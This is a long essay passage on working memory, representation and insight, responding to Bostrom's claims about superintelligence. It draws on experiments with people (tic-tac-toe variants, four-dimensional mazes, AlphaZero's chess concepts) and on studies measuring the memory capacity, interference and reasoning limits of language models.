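According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn's arguments are all about how baffling consciousness seems, and therefore show at most that people couldn't grasp the true theory. People might still find it, just as physicists can use quantum mechanics to predict how particles behave even if nobody can really picture a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry claim only to have shown that McGinn's argument fails, not that nothing is beyond people's reach.

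McGinn's argument wouldn't support Bostrom's point about working memory even if it succeeded. McGinn suggests that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. If he is right, holding more parts in mind at once wouldn't help. To understand consciousness, a mind would need a different way of forming concepts.

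Vlerick and Boudry's distinction between having a true theory and grasping it is more useful. Suppose a process depends on twenty variables, and no smaller group of them shows any pattern. Scientists might find the equation with a computer, test it, and use it to make accurate predictions, without anyone being able to see how the variables fit together. They would have the true theory without grasping it. The argument from universality supports the claim that people could have the theory, but it doesn't show whether they could grasp it, as Bostrom thinks a mind with more working memory might.

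Vlerick and Boudry think this kind of grasp is irrelevant to whether people can have scientific knowledge. They point out that people have often grasped theories that turned out to be false. That is a good reason not to treat a feeling of clarity as evidence that a theory is true, but grasp can still affect how quickly people make discoveries. Someone who sees how the parts of a problem fit together often knows what to try next, while someone who can only follow the equation may have to try everything. People can also extend their grasp. The philosopher Robert McCauley observed that a moving Earth once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

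More working memory might therefore give a mind a grasp of relations that people can only calculate. Nobody has shown that it would, because no known mind can hold forty unrelated items and report what that is like. It is easier to judge whether a mind with more working memory could reach answers that people can't. People with unlimited time and paper could reach the same answers, so a fixed increase in working memory is not a qualitative advance in principle. It can be one in practice, as the search through the cards shows, though a faster mind with an ordinary working memory could gain the same advantage. The argument therefore needs "in any time they are likely to have" in place of "however long they think". Even then, it applies only to relations that people haven't found a way to split, sort or summarise.

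## Could better representations matter more than more room?

Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9 without repeating any. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Ann picks 2, Ben picks 5, and Ann picks 8. Ben is thinking of picking 6.

To check that move, Ben has to remember who holds which digits while he does several sums. With 5 and 6 he would need 4, so Ann would pick 4 to stop him. She would then hold 2, 4 and 8, and could win with either 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 3 (4 + 8 + 3). Both digits are free and Ben can take only one, so picking 6 loses.

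Ben could instead write the digits in a square:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different digits does. Ann and Ben are therefore playing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). She has two opposite corners and he has the centre. Many people who have played the game know that Ben loses if he takes a corner, and that he should take one of the sides, which are the remaining odd digits.

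The possible moves and their results are the same as before, but Ben has much less to keep in mind. A list of the eight winning combinations contains 24 digits. The square contains only nine, and he can see the combinations as lines. If he has no paper, he can learn the square as three chunks, 276, 951 and 438.

A good representation can substitute for a larger working memory, but only for problems that it fits. If the target were 16, there would again be eight winning combinations, but no arrangement of the digits would turn them into the lines of a square, because the centre of the square lies on four lines and no digit belongs to more than three of the new combinations. A mind with room for all 24 digits wouldn't need the square, and it could also cope with this change to the rules.

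### One problem, several displays

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, use the term "representational effect" for cases like this, in which two displays have the same underlying structure but people find one much harder. They analyse the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move three disks between three poles. In their version, a player can move only one disk at a time, and only if it is the largest on its current pole and will be the largest on the new one.

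If the disks are stacked, the largest is always on top, so the player can't break the third rule and doesn't have to remember it, as she would if they lay side by side. In another version, the player is a waitress carrying coffee. Breaking the second rule would spill coffee in front of a customer, so she doesn't have to memorise that rule either. The puzzle has the same 27 possible arrangements whether the player has to remember a rule or it is built into the objects.

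Zhang and Norman argue that written digits and other objects are more than memory aids. Notes may only store facts, but a well-chosen diagram also shows how they are connected.

In *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998) tested the digit game and two other versions of noughts and crosses on 90 students.

| Version | What players choose from | How to win |
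|---|---|---|
| Lines | Nine circles in a square | Get three in a straight line |
| Colours | Nine large circles, each containing two, three or four small coloured ones | Get three that contain the same colour |
| Digits | The digits 1 to 9 | Get three that add up to 15 |

The students played against a computer that always moved first and never lost. They could draw only if their first two moves were both corners, or the equivalent in the other versions, such as even digits in the digit game. They played until they had drawn ten games in a row, which took the most games with digits, fewer with colours and the fewest with lines, though the difference between colours and lines was small enough to be due to chance.

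Zhang and colleagues attribute the order of difficulty to what each display shows. The centre of the square is on four lines, each corner is on three and each side is on two. In the version with colours, the number of small circles gives the same information. With digits, a player would have to work this out from many sums, and nothing suggests that 2, 4, 6 and 8 are interchangeable. Students also tended to pick large digits such as 9 and 8, which doesn't help.

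The display affected what the students learned as well as how fast they learned it. When the display showed digits, more of them got their ten draws by repeating one sequence of moves, such as 2 and then 4, apparently without noticing the general rule that any two even digits would have worked.

Each student then played a second version, without being told it was related to the first. Students who had just played with lines were not detectably better with digits than students who hadn't. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that people don't easily apply a solution from one display to another, even for a game that most of them have known since childhood.

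### A sense for program code

Ben's square is useful because the human visual system is very good at finding lines. Bostrom thinks a mind could have similar machinery for subjects such as programming, which people must handle with what *Superintelligence 5* calls "slow general reasoning".

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, proposed such machinery for program code and meant the analogy with the brain's visual cortex to be exact. A codic cortex would detect small features of the code, then larger features built from them, much as the visual system gets from edges to objects. It would not design the program or decide what it should do. The forum post *Sensory modality for code* compares the idea to robot football, where an overhead camera only supplies signals and a computer has to find the ball and the robots in them before it can plan tactics.

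Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, puts the senses on the second of five levels of a mind, below concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A sense for code would therefore change the material from which a mind forms its concepts of programs. He asks what such a sense would have to detect to perceive two programs as the same code when both compute the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and keeps adding the last two numbers. The other starts from the requested number, works out the two before it, and works out each of those in the same way. A programmer has to reason to see that the two programs agree, whereas anyone can see that two photographs show the same chair from different sides.

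No sense could do this for every pair of programs, because mathematicians have proved that no procedure can always tell whether two programs give the same results. It could still be useful, as vision is despite optical illusions. A greater difficulty is deciding what should count as the same, since any representation that makes some things obvious is likely to hide others. To get the 30th Fibonacci number, the first program does 28 additions, while the second repeats so much work that it needs over a million steps. A mind that saw the two programs as identical might miss that one is far slower.

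Yudkowsky was describing a design, not reporting an experiment. He also asked whether the chess champion Garry Kasparov has such a sense for chess. Masters take in most of a position from a real game within five seconds, so people may be able to build something like a new sense through practice, although it takes years.

Vision also shows that a powerful faculty can exist alongside a small working memory. The visual system processes a whole scene at once, but people shown a set of coloured squares can remember only three or four of them. A mind with a sense for code might recognise at a glance what a program does and still lose track when comparing six programs.

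### Finding the way in four dimensions

Hardly anyone can picture a fourth dimension of space. This might be because the brain is built for three dimensions, or because nobody has had practice with four. To find out, Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, gave five adults a computer game to play at home.

The game shows the inside of a corridor with four straight stretches joined by three right-angled bends. In the four-dimensional version, one bend goes left or right, one up or down, and one along the fourth dimension, whose two directions the researchers called hot and cold and marked with red and blue. Players have to turn at each bend, which changes where everything lies relative to them. A stretch that was behind the player may now be on her left or towards the cold, so she can't treat the fourth dimension as a separate quality, like the temperature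 of a room.

At the end of the corridor, the player points straight back to the start, which she can no longer see, and the game tells her how many degrees she was off. Random pointing gives an average error of 90 degrees. Someone with perfect three-dimensional reasoning could do much better by ignoring one of the four stretches. If all four are equally long, the true way back is (1, 1, 1, 1) and her answer is (1, 1, 1, 0). The angle θ between them is given by

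cos θ = 3 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.87,

so she would be off by 30 degrees. In the actual mazes, whose stretches vary in length, a simulated player who did this had an average error of 28 degrees. Aflalo and Graziano counted only results clearly below 28 degrees as evidence of four-dimensional reasoning.

| Player | Practice in four dimensions | Error, first ten mazes | Error, last ten mazes | Error in three dimensions, last ten mazes |
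|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 mazes, 323 minutes | 97° | 16° | 17° |
| 2 | 82 mazes, 189 minutes | 79° | 16° | 13° |
| 3 | 52 mazes, 98 minutes | 64° | 8° | 12° |
| 4 | 62 mazes, 242 minutes | 62° | 17° | 7° |
| 5 | 164 mazes, 215 minutes | 73° | 28° | 15° |

Four of the five players passed this test after a few hours of practice, and two of them ended up about as accurate in four dimensions as in three. They improved in two stages. The first player, for example, quickly got to about 46 degrees, stayed there for over a hundred mazes, and then improved again within a few dozen more. The fifth player stopped before any second improvement, so we can't tell whether more practice would have helped.

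These players had clearly learned something that perfect three-dimensional reasoning can't provide, but they may not have learned to picture a four-dimensional space. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, report the psychologist Ranxiao Frances Wang's objection that a player can solve the mazes with algebra. The player could remember the length and direction of each stretch and update the directions at every turn. There are only four lengths to remember, about as many as most people can hold in mind.

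Ogmen and colleagues also describe a 2009 experiment in which Michael Ambinder, Wang and others showed four adults four-dimensional shapes as a series of three-dimensional slices. The participants judged the distance between two corners or the angle of a surface. They got no feedback, so they couldn't use their scores to discover tricks. Depending on the person and the task, the correct answers accounted for 29% to 81% of the variation in their judgements. Ambinder and colleagues thought the participants were using visual images rather than algebra, but called the images primitive and short-lived.

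Distance and angle are familiar even in a four-dimensional shape, so Wang later asked three adults to estimate hypervolume, the four-dimensional equivalent of volume. Their estimates rose with the true values, though researchers disagree about whether this requires a four-dimensional mental picture. In another experiment, twelve people could first explore a four-dimensional cube with coloured sides for up to three hours. Eight of them then reached at least 70% of the points they had to visit around it. In a follow-up, seven of twelve did well on questions such as which colour was opposite green.

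### Old habits in curved spaces

People seem less flexible when they have to judge directions in a curved space. In Widdowson and Wang's *Human navigation in curved spaces* (2022), 24 people travelled along two sides of a triangle in virtual reality and then pointed to where they had started. Eight did this in flat space, eight in a space that curves like a sphere, and eight in one that curves the opposite way. After travelling 20 metres, turning 30 degrees to the right and travelling another 10 metres, a person has to turn about 160 degrees to face the start in flat space, but only about 105 in the spherical one. In both curved spaces, people pointed to where the start would have been in flat space, even when they were given time to explore first.

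In *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment*, Kim and Doeller (2024) found the same habit in 20 adults walking on a small virtual planet. On a sphere, someone can walk from the north pole to the equator, turn 90 degrees, walk the same distance along the equator, turn 90 degrees again and walk straight back to the pole. On flat ground, the angle at that last corner would be 45 degrees. People tended to turn as if the planet were flat, including those who knew the rules of spherical geometry. They had only 28 tries on the sphere, with a smiling or frowning face as feedback, so they might have improved with more practice.

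The same people could still find their way around the planet reasonably well. Kim and Doeller think these people joined several flat maps, each covering a small area. *Wormholes in virtual space* (William Warren and colleagues, 2017) describes people who learned their way around mazes with hidden shortcuts between distant places and never noticed that the layout was impossible. The researchers concluded that people remember a network of places with rough distances between them, rather than a consistent map.

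So getting around a space doesn't show that someone represents it accurately, which is another reason for caution about the four-dimensional mazes. Ogmen and colleagues compare experiments in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice, people could even ride a bicycle through city streets, but in general the world never came to look the right way up, so practice may teach a skill without changing how people see.

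### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its strength might come from sheer computation, new ways of using familiar ideas, or knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for the last two and tried to teach people what they found.

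When AlphaZero's neural network evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that the further a position lies in that direction, the more strongly it shows the concept. They searched for concepts that could explain why AlphaZero had chosen a particular plan, preferring directions that involved as few of the numbers as possible. They then kept only the concepts that both contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones and helped another AI system, which had not known them, to choose moves.

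In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board near the kings. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side, and Schut and colleagues say this is the only plan that keeps its advantage. They gave positions like this to four of the world's best grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. Their comments also suggested they understood and appreciated its plans.

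This is good evidence that AlphaZero's advantage doesn't come only from computation, because the grandmasters got no faster at calculating. But with only four players and before-and-after scores, it's hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style. Schut and colleagues also treat knowledge and representation as interchangeable, but a grandmaster could learn when to regroup her pieces while still thinking about the board as she always has. Many of the new concepts were unusual combinations of ideas that chess players already had, so they were less alien than their origin might suggest.

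### Can people learn every useful representation?

These experiments give some support to critics of Bostrom's claim. If people can learn a representation from a machine, it isn't beyond human thought, however surprising it was at first. AlphaZero's plans would then be the same kind of thing as Ben's square, which seems clever until someone explains it.

However, Schut and colleagues tested only the concepts most likely to be teachable. A concept had to correspond to a simple direction in the network and be useful to another AI before any grandmaster saw it. The researchers accept that they may have missed concepts stored in more complicated ways. The pupils were also among the best chess players alive, who could generalise from a few examples without an explanation in words. Their success doesn't show that an average player would have learned the same concepts, or that grandmasters could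 learn the rest of AlphaZero's concepts.

A defender of Bostrom's claim would still have to show that the rest contains deep ideas, because it might consist of thousands of small adjustments with nothing to understand, as with the light whose switches work at random. AlphaZero's remaining advantage over its pupils doesn't settle this, since it also calculates much faster. Better evidence would be a concept that other AI systems learn easily from a few examples and use to play better, but that grandmasters repeatedly fail to learn. Even then, a better teacher might succeed, just as better notation made multiplication easier.

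A representation that people can learn may still give a machine an advantage in practice. People had played chess for centuries without finding some of these plans. Players in the four-dimensional mazes needed hours to learn what a mind with suitable machinery could presumably do at once, and they may have used a slower method. If a machine had good representations for thousands of subjects, nobody would live long enough to learn them all, even if each could be taught.

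There is more evidence for the benefits of better representations than for those of a larger working memory. Students did better at the same game with a different display, and four adults learned to navigate a space that had baffled them, presumably without any increase in working memory. Nobody has been able to double a person's working memory to see what changes. But each representation helps with a limited range of problems, and the codes that let a mind generalise can also make it confuse the items it holds. Working memory is most useful for new problems, because nobody has yet found a good way to represent them.

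More room could also help a mind find better representations. Ben can use the square as soon as someone shows it to him, but the person who discovered it had to notice something about all eight winning combinations. The digit 5 belongs to four of them, each even digit to three and each other odd digit to two, which matches the number of lines through the centre, each corner and each side of the square. A person can find this pattern by writing out the combinations and counting, if she thinks to do so. A mind that could hold all 24 digits at once might see it immediately.

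## Do AI systems exceed these limits, and what has that changed?

Language models, such as GPT and Claude, already keep far more text available than a person can hold in mind. They write by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, enough for all of *War and Peace*.

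On classic memory tests, models easily beat people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten such tests. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20. The models were also nearly perfect on the other tests, such as keeping track of where people live as they move from city to city.

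The comparison isn't quite fair, because the digits disappeared from the screen before people answered but stayed in the models' context windows. Someone who could still see the list would also get 20 digits right. A context window is more like a sheet of paper than like working memory, so the tests mainly show that models can read what is in their context.

### Text that is available but hard to use

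Transformers process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads compare the current position with every earlier one, assign each a weight, and combine information from those positions according to the weights. Unlike a person with a notebook, a model can therefore check all the earlier text at once. With a large enough context window, it could read 200,000 numbered cards and compare each with all the earlier ones. It might still miss a matching pair, because so many of the numbers look alike.

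Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested how well models cope with similar items. They repeatedly paired each of 46 categories, such as "landform", with a new word, and mixed the pairs at random. The model had to give the latest word for each category. If "landform: valley" came before "landform: dune", the right answer was "dune".

As the number of words per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling. The models' mistakes were mostly earlier words from the same category. At 400 words per category, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the text the same length, so length wasn't the cause. Models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) better resisted interference from earlier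 words, but models with longer context windows did not. Telling a model to ignore the earlier words hardly helped.

A person with a pencil would cross out each old word and have 46 left to read. A model can't erase anything from its context window, so the old words keep interfering with the new ones. Companies have since replaced the models in this experiment. The 2026 models scored almost perfectly on Wang and colleagues' test about people moving house, in which new facts also replace old ones, but that test was short enough for people to take.

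### How many pairs can a model keep apart?

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured something closer to Cowan's number. They gave a model a list of pairs, each linking a name to a task, followed by some filler text, and then asked for the task that went with one of the names. There were 25 possible tasks, so guessing would be right 4% of the time. They defined a model's capacity, K₅₀, as the number of pairs at which its recall has fallen halfway from its score with a single pair to the level of guessing. Across 11 small models, capacity grew with the number of parameters, N, according to the formula

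K₅₀ = c × N^0.82,

where c is a constant. Doubling the parameters therefore increases capacity by about 77%, though the data are compatible with anything from 60% to 140%. The largest of these models had 3 billion parameters, so it would be rash to extend the formula to the leading commercial models, which are far larger.

In a cruder test of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, capacities ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the test's maximum.

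| Family | Size in billions of parameters | Capacity in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

Pythia models barely improved with size. Models trained with newer methods had a median capacity of 16, compared with 3 for older ones, which suggests that training matters as well as size. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no such difference among the 11 small models once they accounted for size, but only three of those were new. They also trained tiny networks on this task alone. Those with 5 million parameters learned to handle three or four pairs, whereas the formula predicts less than one. The researchers point out that the two figures measure different things, but the result shows that even a very small network can learn to keep a few pairs apart.

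These capacities aren't directly comparable with human ones. A model that gets half of 16 pairs right holds about eight by Cowan's method of counting. The two measurements also disagree. OPT-1.3B has a capacity of 10 in the cruder measurement and 38 in the other, while three GPT-2 models could handle three pairs in one and not even one pair in the other. It would be premature to say that any of these models has a working memory of a particular size.

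### Finding the right item and misreading it

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) looked inside 15 models to see why they fail at N-back with a series of letters. In 2-back, the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is "t". It is a lure, because it matches the letter three places earlier. People make most of their false alarms on lures, and so did the models. In 2-back, they typically said "match" for 79% of lures that were one place away from the right position, but for only 4% of other letters that didn't match.

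Gong measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a model gets better at distinguishing matches from non-matches. The median d′ fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back and 0.52 in 6-back. All the letters were still in the models' context windows, so the decline can't be due to missing letters.

Attention landing on a neighbouring letter can explain only a small share of the real matches that models missed. In these misses, the models' most important attention heads had attended to the wrong place only 7% to 16% of the time. In most cases they had attended to the right letter, and the error arose afterwards.

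On more than 90% of false alarms to lures, however, the heads gave more attention to a neighbouring position, usually the lure's, than to the right one, because they seem to search for the current letter. Yet the models' internal activity contained the information needed to reject the lure. A simple statistical classifier could use that activity to tell whether the matching letter was in the right place, and it was almost always correct in 2-back, whereas the models' own answers distinguished the two cases only slightly better than chance.

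Gong then altered the models while they were doing the task.

| Change to the model | Typical effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Make the attention of the main heads more precise | +0.05 |
| Partly blur the identity of every letter except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove an equal number of random features | −0.03 |
| Blur the right letter | −1.54 |

The second change helped in 42 of 43 comparisons. It helped larger models more, and with it the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back. This is strong evidence that these models fail because other letters interfere, and Oberauer argues that people fail for a similar reason. The result also fits Frankland and colleagues' prediction that any mind with shared codes will have some trouble keeping items apart. The change isn't a practical fix, though, because the experimenter has to know which letter is the right one.

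Gong's models have at most 14 billion parameters and are several generations old. Wang and colleagues found nearly perfect scores on 1-back to 3-back even for newer models with 8 billion parameters. Gong's models had to answer immediately, and every test sequence contained four lures, which may explain part of the difference in scores. Giving the same models both tests would show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

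### Claude's workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to find out how much a larger model has ready for use at one time. They work at Anthropic and mostly studied one of the company's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Claude models have since replaced. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate specialised systems and that we are conscious of the small amount of information available to all of them at once.

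To find something similar in Claude, the researchers looked for internal activity that could lead it to say particular words. At each layer, the model's state at a position is a long list of numbers, h. They calculated how a small change in that list would affect the final layer, from which Claude chooses its words, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

This gives a direction of activity for each word in Claude's vocabulary. When the activity at some position points strongly in the "orange" direction, Claude is ready to say or use that word, even while writing about something else.

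In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The directions for the words "nine" and then "seven" became active in successive layers, though neither word appeared in its answer. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Claude was reading a Spanish text. Claude then said the text was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the text in Spanish. So it seems to use the workspace for answering questions and reasoning but not for routine writing. When the researchers blocked the workspace altogether, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", according to Anthropic.

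About 25 word directions were active at once, but many were for related words. When Claude had read only "shark", the workspace also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked which ones were in the workspace after each comma.

| List | Words from the list in the workspace |
|---|---|
| Unrelated words, all layers together | about 6 |
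| Unrelated words, one layer | 1 or 2 |
| Words from one category | nearly all 80, including words Claude hadn't read yet |

The workspace held about six unrelated words, however long the list grew. With related words, Claude was probably keeping the category active rather than remembering 80 separate items. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals left the workspace within a few words.

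Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare these results with the three or four items they give for human working memory. They think 25 is too high, because several words can describe one object or scene. They think Claude holds about six coherent ideas. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory and discussed the study with one of its authors while it was under way, so they are not entirely independent.

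Six is surprisingly close to the human range for a model that can repeat whole pages, but it may not be a firm limit. Claude was reading the lists, not trying to memorise them, and might keep more words ready if a task required it. The method also misses ideas that take more than one token, and it counted a word as present if it was among the 25 most active in any workspace layer. Asking Claude to do two things at once gave better evidence of a bottleneck. It could keep two concepts active together, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while keeping another concept in mind.

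If these results hold for other models, a model with a million-token window is closer to a person with an ordinary working memory and an extraordinarily good notebook than to the mind Bostrom imagined, which could hold far more chunks in view at once.

### Reasoning with and without writing

Language models are also limited to a fixed number of sequential steps before they produce each token, because information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. To multiply 48 by 19 without writing anything down first, a model has to find the partial products and add them in a single pass through the layers. If it first writes "480", it can look back at that number and use all its layers for the next step. Dehaene and Naccache describe this as a loop, because what the model writes becomes part of what it reads.

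The limit should matter most for nested problems, where each level depends on the one inside it. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets. The models' predictions stayed accurate as the sequences got longer at the same depth, but got worse as the nesting got deeper, even though the correct prediction was the same in both cases.

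The researchers also gave ten long sums to GPT-5.1 Instant, which answers without reasoning at length. It solved all five with little nesting but only two of the five with seven levels. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length first, solved all ten in three to four minutes each, though it may have used a calculator. Ten sums are too few to prove much, since a gap as large as Instant's would occur by chance about one time in six even if depth made no difference.

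*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 360 sentences like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog, with one to six levels of nesting. Half the sentences described plausible events, and the other half used the same grammar to describe odd ones, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that followed the grammar should do equally well on both. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered the simplest questions, such as who seated the waiter.

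| Levels of nesting | Plausible, no written reasoning | Plausible, with written reasoning | Odd, no written reasoning | Odd, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 98% | 67% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 95% | 43% | 92% |

Without written reasoning, Claude relied more on plausibility as the nesting got deeper. When it reasoned in writing, the same model got 92% of the answers right even on odd sentences with six levels. This closely resembles Miller and Chomsky's view that people know the rule for nesting but lack the working space to apply it many times. But besides adding space, writing gives the model more time to calculate and a chance to check its work.

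It can also lead to new mistakes. When asked how many people or things a sentence mentioned, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude sometimes found the right number and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people on sentences with up to four levels. On plausible sentences, scores were 83% at one level, 67% at two, 39% at three and 72% at four. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence, so the apparent recovery at four levels probably means little.

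### Sentences that people misread

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, made a better comparison, with 31 models and ten people for each sentence and question. They included three main kinds of difficulty:

| Sentence | Main difficulty | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5, little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
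| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Two levels of nesting | 32% | 90% | 98% |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Several negatives | 28% | 63% | 83% |
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | A misleading beginning | 26% | 59% | 47% |

The last row is an average over four types of sentence. In this example, readers first read "the deer" as what the man hunted, and have to give up that interpretation when they reach "ran".

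GPT-5 far outperformed people on sentences with nested clauses. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that this is because language models have larger working memories. People saw each word for 0.4 seconds and couldn't look back, while the models had access to the whole sentence. But English readers in Vasishth and colleagues' experiments did badly even when they could reread nested sentences, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to Madhusudan and colleagues, Daniel Hardt found in 2025 that an earlier model, GPT-4, was already accurate up to three or four levels of nesting.

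The misleading sentences are harder for GPT-5 because it has to discard something instead of holding more. Models had similar trouble with overwritten words in Wang and Sun's experiment. Reasoning at greater length raised GPT-5's scores on the four types by 29 to 55 percentage points, so it can usually correct a misreading when it reasons for longer.

The evidence on stacked mental states is weaker. In 2024, Winnie Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did about as well as adults on true-or-false questions about what characters think, and better at the sixth order. But a model could use the same shortcuts Wilson and colleagues found in such questions, so their story about the moving drawing would be a fairer test. Newer models should also be tested on it, since GPT-4 is long out of date.

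### Does a vast store of knowledge bring insight?

Like Zacharias Dase, language models could have a vast memory without much insight. They have been trained on far more mathematics than any person could read and might only be repeating it.

An episode in October 2025 seemed to confirm this. Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that the model had found solutions in published papers that he hadn't known about. That was useful, but the model succeeded through search and memory.

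In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, to solve Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each line, so nobody has to rely on a company's claim that it is correct. The mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that people had to reconstruct what Erdős had meant to ask, and that although nobody had found this result in earlier work, similar results with similar proofs already existed.

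The proof shows that a system with a vast memory can do more than repeat what it has stored, but it doesn't show that the memory produced the insight. GPT-5.2 Pro differs from earlier models in its training as well as in how long it can reason, and Aristotle can try many proofs and discard those that Lean rejects. With enough attempts and a reliable checker, a system could find a new proof while relating only a few facts at a time. When one model solves problems that its predecessor couldn't, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from memory, training or search.

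To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to change a model's memory and leave everything else the same. Some experiments come close. Gong reduced interference in models without retraining them, and the models did better. When Anthropic blocked Claude's workspace, Claude lost much of its ability to reason. Wang and colleagues made models read the material, save at most four notes, and answer from the notes alone. The models' scores on several memory tests became much more like people's, but their mistakes did not.

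The same method could test Bostrom's claim more directly. Researchers could give a model problems that depend on many unfamiliar facts and let it keep four notes, then eight, then sixteen and so on, with the same amount of reasoning each time. If some problems remained out of reach with four notes, however long the model worked, but became easy with sixteen, that would be evidence that the amount it can hold matters in its own right. Wang and colleagues allowed free text, but this test would need very short notes, because a model can fit many facts into four paragraphs.
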